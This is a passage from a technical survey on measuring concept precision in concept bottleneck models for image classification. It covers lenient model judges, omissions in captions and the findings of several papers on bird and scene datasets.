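With s = 1 and f = 0.3, a model with a true precision of 0.40 scores 0.58, and one with 0.70 scores 0.79. Even a model whose concepts were all wrong would score 0.30. Leniency also makes models look more alike, here shrinking the gap between the first two from 0.30 to 0.21. The values of s and f are invented, but the upward bias follows from the instruction. Asking GPT-4o about randomly chosen concepts would help show how much leniency raises each score.

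*VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of whether multimodal models give visually correct reasons for their answers, gives its annotating model the opposite instruction, to report a concept only where the visual evidence for it is clear. If that rule were used to measure precision, doubtful concepts would count as absent and the score would be lower. Two papers could therefore report different precision for the same model because of one sentence in the annotator's prompt.

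Jeon and colleagues also tested three of the models using CUB's human annotations instead of GPT-4o. Precision was 23.7% for Oikarinen and colleagues' model, 55.2% for VLG-CBM and 62.8% for the locality-aware model, between 13 and 21 points below the GPT-4o figures. The ranking stayed the same, which is some reassurance. But the test also replaced GPT-4o's phrases with CUB's attributes, so the drop can't be attributed to GPT-4o's leniency alone.

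### Whether the judges agree with people

GPT-4o is a consistent judge. When Jeon and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, Yang and colleagues' model produced the same lists in every run, so any change in precision came from GPT-4o. The standard deviation of precision was only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. But GPT-4o can repeat the same mistake in every run, so its judgments have to be checked against people's.

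The closest evidence comes from factory inspection. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria et al., 2025) used the multimodal model Gemma 3 to label concepts in photographs of products, some of them defective. On 400 images labelled by people, Gemma 3 was right in 91.3% of its decisions.

For photographs of hazelnuts, Stropeni and colleagues also calculated precision and recall. Accuracy was 93%, but precision averaged 0.76 across the concepts and recall averaged 0.77. The gap arises because, as in CUB, correctly predicted absences keep accuracy high. Precision was 0.71 for concepts linked to defects. Spread-out features such as "uneven tone" were the most difficult, and they note that experts may find these arbitrary too.

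Even these figures may overstate how well a judge would do with only the image. The prompt to Gemma 3 included what the object was, whether it was defective and what the defect was. Given that a hazelnut has a hole, a model can mark the concepts that usually go with holes without detecting them in the image, much as a bird classifier can infer a tern's attributes from its species.

Agreement was lower in *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), where a language model and human annotators graded whether AI systems had produced correct outputs in several media. They agreed on 70.8% of 1,499 judgments, and on 66.5% of the 415 that involved images. Scott's π, which corrects for chance, is

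π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score for images was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grading a whole output is a different task from checking for "a red head", so this score is only weak evidence of a concept judge's error rate, but it is a reason not to assume that the rate is small. *CBX-Bench* (2026) proposes replacing the single judge with a "human-aligned" council of multimodal models for judging CBM explanations.

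A modest amount of human labelling would make a single judge more useful. If people check a sample of its decisions, they can estimate s and f, and the earlier formula then gives the true precision:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

If the measured precision is 0.77, s = 0.95 and f = 0.30, the corrected precision is 0.72. The sample has to include concepts from each model, because f may differ between them. A judge may easily reject an absurd concept but accept "black legs" on a tern in long grass, so a model whose errors are typical of the species could get a more inflated score than one whose errors are random.

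## Why text explanations leave out features that are in the image

A caption may mention only some of the features in a photograph, whereas GPT-4o has to accept or reject every concept when it judges a list against the photograph. In an example from Yamaguchi and Nishida, the captioning model BLIP described the wire fence, the leaves on the ground and the blurry background in a photograph of a Yellow-bellied Flycatcher, but none of the bird's colours or parts. A reader of this caption couldn't tell whether the bird's bill is dark, pale or out of view.

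An omission is a feature that is visible in an image but missing from the text. Omissions can lower measured concept precision when a researcher uses text instead of attribute labels as the reference. If the model correctly detects a dark bill that the caption doesn't mention, the detection counts as an error.

### Where omissions come from

People who describe a photograph mention only a small part of what is in it. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) measured this in 500 photographs with detailed labels. The photographs had an average of 8.04 main objects, and captions mentioned an average of 2.7 of them, about a third. Attributes such as bill shape are probably mentioned less often than whole objects, because a writer who doesn't mention the bird won't describe its bill.

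*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) compared captions with object labels in COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs. Captions mentioned the most under-reported object only about half as often as it appeared. This tendency to leave out available information is called reporting bias. People mention what is notable or distinctive. They might write "a yellow bird" but rarely "a yellow banana", because readers already assume that bananas are yellow. This is a problem for concept lists like CUB's, which include ordinary features, such as black eyes, that a caption writer has little reason to mention.

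Captioning models learn from human captions, so they leave out the same things people do. Training for a classification task can shift their descriptions toward distinguishing features. After Yamaguchi and Nishida trained their model to classify birds, its text for California Gulls came to include the yellow beak, a key feature of that species. Its text for the flycatcher began with "a small green and yellow bird" but still left out the bill, eyes and wings.

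Instructions also affect which features people and models leave out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that people under-report by default, but that their instructions change what they omit. Annotators for one dataset were told to "not describe things that might have happened in the future or past", which may have led them to describe the visible objects more closely. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the "smallest sufficient set" of visible features that supported a class. If a red head is enough to identify the bird, the best answer to that prompt leaves out the bird's other features.

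Text explanations also leave out features because few people would write or read a full list for every photograph. In *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models*, Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) generated captions for CUB that list every attribute a bird has, in sentences such as "this bird has dagger beak shape". These captions, which also included some random filler words, averaged 181 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the radiologists' reports in the same study averaged 63.

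Captioning models also miss fine details. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) shrank images to 256 by 256 pixels before the captioning model BLIP-2 described them. At that size, a bird's eye may cover only a few pixels. They found that captions often used a general term, such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern. A caption can't show whether the model failed to detect the dots or detected them and left them out. Asking the model directly whether the pattern is dotted would help tell these cases apart.

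### Text precision and text recall

A text can be wrong about an image by mentioning something absent or by leaving out something present. Two separate measures capture this:

text precision = features in the text that are present / all features in the text

text recall = features in the text that are present / all features present in the image

Suppose a photograph of a woodpecker shows 12 features from a concept list, and a caption mentions 4 of them and nothing else. The caption's text precision is 1.0 and its text recall is 0.33. If the writer adds a yellow bill that isn't in the photograph, precision falls to 4/5, or 0.80, and recall stays the same. If the writer instead leaves out one of the 4 correct features, recall falls to 0.25 and precision stays at 1.0.

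Text recall is harder to measure because it requires a full list of what is in the image. CUB provides one for its bird photographs, but most images have none, so researchers often have a model write it. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) does this for explanations of answers to questions about images. A model selects the relevant visual concepts, and the Concept Attribution score is the share of them that the explanation mentions. The paper's Visual Fidelity score, which comes from earlier work, is close to text precision. A model turns the explanation's visual claims into questions, a vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of yes answers.

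Concept Attribution and Visual Fidelity scores can be far apart. In one example, the question was about the relationship between a cow and a sheep. The explanation mentioned both animals, which were the only concepts on the list, so it scored 1.0 for Concept Attribution. It scored only 0.33 for Visual Fidelity because the image didn't establish the explanation's claims about grazing and how the animals relate. The model's answer, symbiosis, was also wrong. Several participants in the user study questioned the lists of concepts, and one suggested giving more weight to the relevant concepts.

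Choi and Lim had human labels, which avoids the problem of a model choosing the list. They asked BLIP-2 and a larger model, LLaVA-NeXT, to describe images from six datasets in detail. A language model then read each caption without the image and decided whether it implied a given attribute, allowing for synonyms and implied meanings. They calculated precision and recall separately for each attribute and averaged the results:

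| Dataset | BLIP-2 precision | BLIP-2 recall | LLaVA-NeXT precision | LLaVA-NeXT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Waterbirds | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| RAF-DB (emotions) | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Stanford40 (actions) | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
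| Average | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The gap is widest for BLIP-2 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "blond hair" and "eyeglasses". The attributes implied by its captions were usually present, but the captions implied only about a fifth of the attributes in the images. LLaVA-NeXT, which wrote much longer captions in the examples shown, had higher recall on every dataset and the same average precision, so more detailed captions aren't necessarily less accurate. Its precision was lower than BLIP-2's on the texture dataset, DTD, perhaps partly because DTD gives each image only one texture label. A caption that correctly describes a second texture would therefore lower precision.

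Choi and Lim attribute the low recall mainly to the varied wording of captions, but their examples include three problems. For a man with blond hair, BLIP-2 mentioned his beard and jacket but omitted his hair. LLaVA-NeXT mentioned "light-colored hair", which is true but too vague to count as blond. For a drawing of an ant, BLIP-2 described "a diagram of a fly and a bee", which is a recognition error. All three problems lower recall, so BLIP-2's recall of 0.37 makes complete omissions look more common than they were. Newer captioning models probably do better on all three.

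Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues scored omissions and inventions separately for explanations of a classification. They gave four multimodal models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 4 Scout, one or five labelled images of each of two to four classes. The models then had to classify a new image and explain the choice in a set format. GPT-5-thinking-mini scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine measures of quality, including one for omissions and one for hallucinations. On the omission scale, 5 means that the explanation leaves out no key concept, 4 means one omission and 3 means a few. The hallucination scale works the same way for features that aren't in the image. Higher scores are better on both:

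| Explanation format | Omission score | Hallucination score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 3.62 | 4.46 | 93.6% |
| List of features | 3.62 | 4.81 | 93.1% |
| Features with if-then rules | 3.70 | 4.77 | 92.3% |
| Formal logic | 2.31 | 4.40 | 90.1% |

In every format, the models left out features more often than they invented them. Lists contained fewer invented features than free text but just as many omissions. Some of those omissions occurred because the prompt for lists asked for the smallest sufficient set of features, and the judge then marked the explanation down for being short. Formal logic had by far the most omissions. With this format, the model Qwen3 VL 8B averaged 1.06 for omissions, almost the worst possible score, and 4.16 for hallucinations, yet it classified 83% of the images correctly.

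Leaving out features was only weakly related to getting the class wrong, with a rank correlation of about 0.13 to 0.18 between the omission score and correct classification. The correlation was stronger, at 0.30 to 0.35 in the three formats without formal logic, for a score of how well the explanation separated the predicted class from the alternatives. So an explanation that gave a few distinguishing features was a better sign of a correct answer than one that listed every feature.

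Three researchers scored 192 explanations to check the judge. The judge's omission scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the average human scores, but its hallucination scores had a correlation of only 0.38. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to most explanations scoring near 5 for hallucinations, which left little variation to rank. Even so, the human scores support the judge's omission scores more strongly than its hallucination scores.

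### When the text is the reference

In the studies above, the text was what researchers were grading. The effect of an omission changes when a text serves as the reference for grading a CBM's concepts. Suppose a model activates 10 concepts for a photograph, 8 of them are present, and the caption names 4 of those 8:

| Active concepts | Number | Judged by attribute labels | Judged by the caption |
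|---|---|---|---|
| Present, in the caption | 4 | correct | correct |
| Present, not in the caption | 4 | correct | wrong |
| Absent | 2 | wrong | wrong |
| **Precision** | | **0.80** | **0.40** |

Half of the model's correct concepts now count as errors. In general, if a model has A active concepts and a true precision of p, then p·A of them are present. If the text mentions a fraction r of these and never invents a feature, r·p·A concepts count as correct. Dividing by A gives the measured precision:

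m = r·p

Here r is 0.5 and p is 0.8, so m is 0.4. If the caption left out half of a model's concepts, the model could score only 0.5 even if it made no mistakes. BLIP-2's captions for CelebA implied about 19% of the attributes that were present. If the captions mentioned a model's correct concepts at the same rate, a perfect model would score about 0.19.

The caption alone can't show how much of a low score comes from omissions. In the worked case, the caption leaves out 6 of the 10 concepts, and the text doesn't show which of those are in the image. True precision could be anywhere from 0.40, if none of the 6 are present, to 1.0, if all of them are. Excluding the 6 from the score doesn't help, because the other 4 all count as correct and precision is automatically 1.0. To estimate true precision, someone has to check a sample of the model's concepts against the images, estimate r from that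 sample and calculate p = m/r.

The formula fails when the text invents features. Suppose the caption in the worked case also includes one of the two absent concepts, so that 5 of the 10 count as correct. Measured precision is 0.5, and dividing by r gives a true precision of 1.0, which makes a model with two errors look perfect. If the text mentions a share h of the model's wrong concepts, the full formula is

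m = r·p + h·(1 − p)

This has the same form as the formula for a lenient judge. h is likely to be high when the captioner and the CBM make the same mistakes. For example, both might have learned to associate terns with black legs, and report black legs even when grass hides them.

Dividing measured precision by r gives true precision only if r is the share of the model's correctly detected features that appear in the text. The text's overall recall is more convenient, since researchers can measure it once for a captioner and apply it to every model, but it tends to be lower than r because conspicuous features are both easier to detect and likelier to be in a caption. Suppose a photograph has 30 attributes, 9 of them conspicuous. The caption includes 6 of those 9 and none of the other 21, so its overall recall is 6/30, or 0.20. The model's 8 correct concepts include 6 conspicuous ones, of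 which 4 are in the caption, so r is 4/8, or 0.50. Dividing the measured precision of 0.40 by 0.20 instead of 0.50 would give a true precision of 2.0, which is impossible.

The same caption also overstates the model's recall. The model found 4 of the caption's 6 features, a measured recall of 0.67, but only 8 of the 30 features in the image, a true recall of 0.27. The measured recall is higher because the caption leaves out most of the subtle attributes that the model missed.

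Since r depends on the model, measuring precision against text can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose two models each activate 10 concepts for an image. The first gets 6 right, all conspicuous, and the caption mentions 4 of those 6. The second gets 9 right, 3 conspicuous and 6 subtle, and the caption mentions 2 of those 9. Measured against the caption, the first model's precision is 0.40 and the second's is 0.20, although their true precisions are 0.60 and 0.90. The second model scores lower because its correct detections count as errors when the caption leaves them out, and people often don't mention subtle details.

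Multiplying the average p by the average r can underestimate average measured precision, because a model may be more precise and a caption more detailed in close-up photographs. For example, p might be 0.9 and r 0.7 for close-ups, but p 0.5 and r 0.3 for distant shots. With equal numbers of each, average measured precision is 0.39, while the product of the averages is 0.35. The gap will grow if p and r vary together more strongly.

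### Three designs that use text

Alukaev and colleagues, Yamaguchi and Nishida, and *Caption Bottleneck Models* each give text a different role in the model. All three tested their designs on CUB, whose attribute labels make it possible to calculate precision, but none used that precision to measure explanation quality.

Alukaev and colleagues use text during training to learn concepts without concept labels. One network takes an image, such as a chest x-ray, and another takes the accompanying text, such as the radiologist's report. Each produces a list of zeros and ones and predicts the class from it. Training penalises the two networks when their lists differ, which discourages the image network from using features that can't be put into words. Each concept's name consists of the words that most strongly activate its unit in the text network. After training, the image network classifies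 images without the text network.

They warn that "vital concepts consistently omitted in text" could harm the model. Suppose that reports mention a small build-up of fluid only half the time it is present. If the image network gives a 90% probability that there is fluid, the chance that the report mentions it is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. A network that learns to match the reports would then score the concept 0.45 and, with a cut-off of 0.5, leave it inactive. Omissions in training text therefore lower a model's true recall, unlike omissions in reference text, which lower its measured precision. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* addresses the training problem by modelling whether a feature is present separately from whether a person would mention it.

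Alukaev and colleagues' experiments barely test the effect of omissions. When they replaced 10% of the descriptions of simple drawings with random ones, the classification score (F1) fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. But unlike consistent omissions, random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. Their CUB captions list every attribute in the labels and so have no omissions, which leaves the x-ray reports as the only text that could have natural ones.

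Their quality measures compare the learned units with human attributes over the whole dataset. Disentanglement is high when each unit captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high when each attribute is captured by a single unit. On CUB, their model scored 0.21 for disentanglement and 0.20 for completeness, while a standard CBM scored 0.16 on both. On the x-rays, every model they tested scored 0.04 or less. They also showed a radiologist sets of x-rays with the words for a concept and one unrelated word, and asked which word didn't belong. Over ten questions, their model scored 0.72, against 0.66 for Oikarinen and colleagues' design. One of the concepts had the words "pneumothorax", "effusions" and "atelectasis", which are three different findings. To calculate precision for that concept, someone would first have to decide which of the three must be in the x-ray for the concept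 to count as present.

Yamaguchi and Nishida's model writes an explanation for each new image, but their main classifier receives the image's features as well as the text, so a prediction can depend on something the explanation leaves out. With BLIP as the text generator, accuracy on ImageNet was 67.8% with text and image features and 18.3% with text alone. With a larger generator, LLaVA-v1.6, the figures were 74.4% and 73.7%, so fuller text nearly closed the gap. When Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the text for CUB photographs with random words, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 44.4%, still far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. The classifier uses the text, but it can identify many of the birds without a useful description.

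They measure explanation quality with CLIP-Score, which is the similarity CLIP finds between the image and the text, and with a fluency measure based on the language model GPT-2. On CUB, their explanations had a CLIP-Score of 0.79, against 0.69 for the concepts of Oikarinen and colleagues' model. They take this as evidence that their explanations are more factual. CLIP-Score responds to invented content, but it is a single number for the whole text, so it doesn't show how many features are wrong or missing. The comparison may also favour full sentences, because a caption that mentions the wire fence and the leaves has more to match in the photograph than a short phrase such as "green head", even if both are true.

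In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, the classifier receives only text, so a feature that the captions leave out can't affect the prediction directly. This alone doesn't show that the text is a faithful explanation. Several parts of the design should reduce omissions. A language model writes a checklist of attributes suited to the dataset, such as colour, shape, texture and the details of parts. A captioning model, Qwen3-VL-2B for most datasets, follows this checklist to write five captions for each image, with different amounts of randomness. A program then removes class names and group names, and a text classifier averages its predictions over the five captions. Task accuracy on CUB is 76.9%.

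Several captions can mention more of an image's features than a single caption. If each caption has a 30% chance of mentioning the bill colour, and the captions are independent, the chance that at least one of five mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. More captions also mean more false features. Under the same assumption, a false feature with a 5% chance of appearing in each caption has a 23% chance of appearing in at least one of the five. In practice the captions aren't independent, because the same model writes them all from the same image, and a detail it can't detect will be missing from all five.

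The paper extracts concepts from the captions by finding phrases whose removal lowers the score for the correct class, then grouping similar phrases. It reports that GPT-3.5 accepted 92% of the concepts for CUB. But GPT-3.5 judged whether each phrase was associated with the species, not whether it was true of a photograph. "Black underparts" would be accepted for a Black Tern even if the bird in the image had white underparts. Two other measures, which compare the concepts with the class name and with the concepts of other classes, don't use the photographs either.

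The paper also tested adding the correct species' top concept to each caption for the 20 bird species that the model most often got wrong, which raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. This fits the idea that captions leave out features the classifier needs. However, the added phrase was partly a hint about the answer, because it came from the correct species, and it may not have described anything visible in that photograph. The paper comes closest to checking precision in a figure with a few bird photographs, where concepts that didn't match the image or couldn't be verified from it are marked by hand. It doesn't turn these marks into a score.

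## Models that classify well with low concept precision

Captions that leave things out can make a good model look imprecise, so the best evidence on how often concepts are wrong comes from datasets with human attribute labels. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, used three of them to check CLIP. They had CLIP score each image for the dataset's own attributes, without any further training, and fitted a linear classifier to the scores:

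| Dataset | Concepts | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 312 | 75.8% | 24.4% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | 90.1% | 49.0% |
| RIVAL | 18 | 95.6% | 58.9% |

The paper doesn't define concept accuracy, and its CUB figure of 24.4% is hard to interpret as binary accuracy. Marking every attribute absent would score about 90%, and CLIP would have to mark at least 206 absent attributes as present to score as low as it did. The figure may be the overlap between the highest-scoring concepts and the true ones, which would make it close to precision for a fixed-length list, at about two and a half times chance. Because this is a guess, the study shows that CLIP's concepts were poor on CUB but doesn't establish their precision.

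### One image encoder, two kinds of concept score

Panousis and Marcos did calculate concept precision, and their experiments give the fullest evidence of the gap between it and accuracy. They built two versions of each model on the same CLIP image encoder. The first uses a predictor trained on human attribute labels to turn the encoder's output into concept scores. The second, VLM-based version uses CLIP's similarity scores instead.

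Both versions need a way to keep their lists short. Panousis and Marcos add a mask, a layer that also takes the encoder's output and gives each concept a value z(j) between 0 (off) and 1 (on) for that image. The total for species y becomes

s(y) = Σ z(j)·w(y, j)·c(j)

so a concept that is off contributes nothing. The mask is trained to help classification while keeping few concepts on, and they tried three penalties for this. The ℓ1 penalty is the sum of the mask values. The ℓ0 penalty approximates the number of concepts that are on. The Bernoulli method treats each mask value as the probability of a coin toss and penalises departures from a starting assumption that any given concept has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on. They then apply a threshold to the mask and retrain the final layer on the concepts that remain.

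To pick the threshold and compare models, they use Clarity, the harmonic mean of sparsity S (the share of concepts that are inactive), precision P and task accuracy A:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Clarity is the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and accuracy, so it is closer to the lowest of the three than an ordinary average would be. One VLM-based model had a sparsity of 0.956, a precision of 0.183 and an accuracy of 0.764, which gives an ordinary average of 0.63 but a Clarity of 0.38. Panousis and Marcos want low precision to lower the score this much because they don't think high accuracy can make up for false concepts. Sparsity has little influence on the CUB scores, since even a list of 50 concepts leaves 84% of the 312 inactive. Because Clarity combines the truth of the concepts with the quality of the classifier, the separate figures are more informative here.

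### Birds and scenes

The table shows each model with the larger of two CLIP encoders, at the threshold where its Clarity is highest. The numbers of active concepts are calculated from the sparsity figures.

| Concept scores | Mask | CUB: active | CUB: precision | CUB: task accuracy | SUN: active | SUN: precision | SUN: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | ℓ1 | 8 | 0.175 | 68.8% | 21 | 0.152 | 60.2% |
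| CLIP similarity | ℓ0 | 51 | 0.153 | 83.2% | 45 | 0.104 | 65.1% |
| CLIP similarity | Bernoulli | 14 | 0.182 | 76.4% | 29 | 0.131 | 62.0% |
| Trained predictor | ℓ1 | 18 | 0.474 | 77.3% | 18 | 0.232 | 57.3% |
| Trained predictor | ℓ0 | 49 | 0.339 | 80.0% | 20 | 0.270 | 59.7% |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 11 | 0.538 | 77.5% | 13 | 0.345 | 56.4% |

The most accurate model on CUB identified 83.2% of the birds, but its precision was 0.153, meaning that about 8 of its 51 active concepts were right. Guessing would give a precision of about 0.10. The model with the highest Clarity (0.72) had a precision of 0.538 and an accuracy of 77.5%. These two models differ in both the number of active concepts and the source of their scores, and high precision is easier with fewer active concepts. The two ℓ0 models allow a fairer comparison because both have about 50 active concepts. The one that used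 human labels had more than double the precision of the other (0.339 versus 0.153), and its accuracy was 3.2 points lower.

In one photograph of a Cactus Wren, for example, 34 attributes are present. The VLM-based ℓ0 model selected 27 concepts for it, of which 2 were right, slightly fewer than expected from 27 random picks. The trained predictor with the Bernoulli mask selected 12 and got 6 right.

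Moving from the smaller CLIP encoder to the larger one raised the accuracy of the three VLM-based models on CUB by 7 to 10 points, but their concept precision stayed low, changing by at most 0.014. Random variation in training is too small to explain the low precision. Over five runs of the VLM-based Bernoulli model, the standard deviation of precision was below 0.01 with either encoder.

Using a Bernoulli mask to learn which concepts to turn on more than doubled accuracy on CUB but did not improve concept precision. When Panousis and Marcos dropped the mask and kept the 16 concepts with the highest CLIP similarity, accuracy was 34.2% and precision was 0.19. With the mask, which kept about 14 concepts, accuracy was 76.4% and precision was 0.18.

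The pattern is similar on SUN, the scene dataset, but the length of the concept lists explains much more of the low precision there than on CUB. The reported sparsity, precision and binary accuracy together imply that an average SUN photograph has about 7 of the 102 attributes, so guessing gives a precision of about 0.07. The VLM-based ℓ0 model activates 45 concepts, which limits its precision to about 0.15. Its actual precision of 0.104 means that it found roughly 5 of the 7 attributes and added 40 false ones. Its main fault is that it activates far too many concepts. On CUB, a perfect list of 51 could have reached about 0.6. SUN also includes attributes such as "scary" and "stressful", on which a model and an annotator could reasonably disagree.

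### Designs taken from other papers

Panousis and Marcos also tested three existing designs that have no mask for individual images. These shorten explanations by setting many of the final layer's weights to zero or, in the case of Sparse-CBM, by a related method. All used CUB's 312 attributes as their concepts. The table compares them with a standard CBM trained on human labels, each at its highest Clarity:

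| Design | Active concepts | Precision | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 20 | 0.653 | 61.7% |
| Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues' design) | 12 | 0.169 | 70.1% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 52 | 0.109 | 55.5% |
| Sparse-CBM | 51 | 0.100 | 34.2% |

The post-hoc CBM picked the right species out of 200 more than half the time, though its active concepts were hardly more accurate than random ones. Changing the strength and type of its sparsity penalty changed its classification accuracy and the number of concepts it listed, but concept precision stayed at about 10% to 11%.

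Panousis and Marcos warn that this comparison may be unfair to the three designs, which were built for large sets of automatically generated concepts. They replaced those sets with CUB's attributes because measuring precision requires labels. A phrase that GPT-3 writes to distinguish one species may suit CLIP better than an attribute name such as "has bill shape specialized". Panousis and Marcos still doubt that the vocabulary explains all of the low precision, because a penalty that favours concepts useful for telling classes apart does not necessarily favour those present in a given photograph.

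The vocabulary doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since Jeon and colleagues found that the label-free CBM's precision on CUB was only 44.7% even with its own generated concepts and a lenient judge. The label-free and post-hoc designs probably also score lower because correct "NOT" bars count as false concepts here.

### What people made of the lists

Panousis and Marcos tested whether Clarity matches people's reactions to explanations. They recruited 50 participants online and did not require any knowledge of birds. Each participant judged 30 of 800 cases, each of which paired one of 100 CUB photographs with the concepts of one of eight models. Participants saw a list of the model's active concepts (up to 70), with those that supported the prediction in green and those that opposed it in red. They used the list to rate whether the model had classified the bird correctly, from −2 ("I'm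 almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("I'm almost sure it's RIGHT"). A model's trust score is its average rating.

Models with trained predictors had an average trust score of 0.79, and VLM-based models had −0.03, which is about the middle of the scale. With roughly 1,500 ratings, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It shows that people without special training tend to doubt a prediction when the list of concepts is poor.

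The study's other main result was a correlation of 0.97 between a model's Clarity and its trust score. The correlation with trust was 0.94 for precision alone, 0.63 for sparsity and −0.47 for task accuracy. Panousis and Marcos conclude that Clarity tracks trust better than its components do. But each correlation is based on only eight models, which is too few to tell whether Clarity or precision tracks trust better. The 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to nearly 1 for Clarity and from about 0.70 to 0.99 for precision.

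The eight points also fall into two clusters. Clarity averaged 0.56 for the models with trained predictors and 0.25 for the VLM-based ones, with little spread within each group. If each group had four models, a variable that recorded only the group would correlate with Clarity at about 0.95. Almost any measure that separates the groups would therefore appear to predict trust. A stronger test would need many models of each kind, to check whether trust rises with Clarity or precision within a group. The paper also reports that Clarity still predicts trust after controlling for sparsity, but this regression uses the same eight points, and sparsity is already part of Clarity.

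Trust in this study means believing that a prediction is correct, whether or not it is. Someone who could always tell whether a prediction was correct would give a model with 75% accuracy an average rating of 1.0. The VLM-based models in the main results classified 59% to 83% of CUB photographs correctly, depending on the encoder and the mask, so an average rating near zero means that people probably underrated them. If anything, people trusted the more accurate models less, although that correlation could easily be due to chance.

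Panousis and Marcos argue that models with low Clarity leave users unable to judge whether a prediction is correct. Testing this requires comparing users' trust ratings for correct predictions with their ratings for wrong ones. Average trust isn't enough, because an explanation could raise trust in both equally without helping users tell them apart.

### Whether accurate concepts are good in other ways

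Debole and colleagues compared a standard CBM with four VLM-based designs, using the same concept lists for all of them. They used CUB with 112 concepts, CelebA, and Shapes3d. In CelebA, the task is to predict a celebrity's labelled gender from 39 other attributes. Shapes3d is a set of computer-drawn scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to predict whether an image shows a red pill shape.

Besides checking whether the concepts matched the labels, they measured disentanglement, impurity and leakage. Disentanglement is 1 if each learned concept carries information about only one true concept, and 0 if it carries equal information about all of them. Impurity compares how strongly the learned concepts predict the true ones with how strongly the true ones predict each other. To measure leakage, they sorted the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. They then trained one classifier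 on the first few true concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, and repeated this as the list grew. If the true labels for "blurry" and "pale skin" predict gender poorly but the model's scores for them predict it well, the scores must contain other information. The leakage score is the second classifier's average advantage over the first, and ranges from 0 to 1.

The table shows three of the five designs. VLG-CBM is the one that takes its concept labels from an object detector. F1 here is for the class, and AUC is for the concepts:

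| Dataset | Design | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Disentanglement | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Standard CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3d | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Shapes3d | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | Standard CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
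| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

On CUB, the label-free CBM classified almost as well as the standard one, but its concepts were far worse. This result, obtained with a shorter concept list and a different measure, agrees with Panousis and Marcos's.

Some of the AUC figures are puzzlingly low. An average of 0.25 on CUB is far below both the 0.5 expected from guessing and the 0.54 that Panousis and Marcos found for CLIP's own scores. The low values look more like average precision, for which guessing on the 112-concept list would give somewhat more than 0.2. The designs are probably ranked correctly either way, but comparing these numbers with AUCs from other papers would be unwise.

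Debole and colleagues write in the abstract that concept accuracy and concept quality "are not strongly correlated". In the body of the journal version, published in 2026, they report more specifically that concept accuracy, disentanglement and impurity are all strongly correlated, while leakage doesn't correlate with disentanglement or impurity. The table fits this account, since within each dataset the designs have the same order for AUC as for disentanglement, but leakage follows no such pattern. On CUB, for example, the standard CBM had the best concepts and the most leakage.

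The first three measures agree partly because they all compare a model's scores with the same labels, and disentanglement and impurity start from the same matrix. Debole and colleagues point out that a model that classifies badly gets a low leakage score because it has little advantage over the true concepts. For example, VLG-CBM's leakage was 0.06 on Shapes3d, where its F1 was only 0.52. Still, the standard CBM's leakage was 0.41 on CelebA, so a designer can't assume that fairly accurate concept scores contain only the information their names describe.

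### Whether precision has to cost accuracy

Selvaraj and colleagues set out to correct CLIP's concepts and improved the classifier too. They kept CLIP frozen and added a layer that adjusts its concept scores, using more detailed features from the image encoder. Their training combines three losses. The first is the ordinary classification loss. The second, a contrastive loss, pulls together the concept scores of images from the same class and pushes apart those of images from different classes. The third compares the scores with human attribute labels, but only for the few images that have them. On CUB this was nine images per species, or 30% of the labels.

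| Dataset | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after | Concept accuracy before | Concept accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 75.8% | 81.5% | 24.4% | 63.5% |
| AwA2 | 90.1% | 93.2% | 49.0% | 81.1% |
| RIVAL | 95.6% | 98.5% | 58.9% | 77.5% |

More accurate concepts may not have caused the better classification. The new layer can use features that the original scores lacked, and the contrastive loss helps separate the classes whether or not the concepts are right. The loss also encourages the model to give every bird of a species the same concepts, which would hide differences between individual birds. However, concept and classification accuracy both rose on CUB and RIVAL as Selvaraj and colleagues added more labelled images, which shows that a model can improve at both at once and suggests that the labels themselves help.

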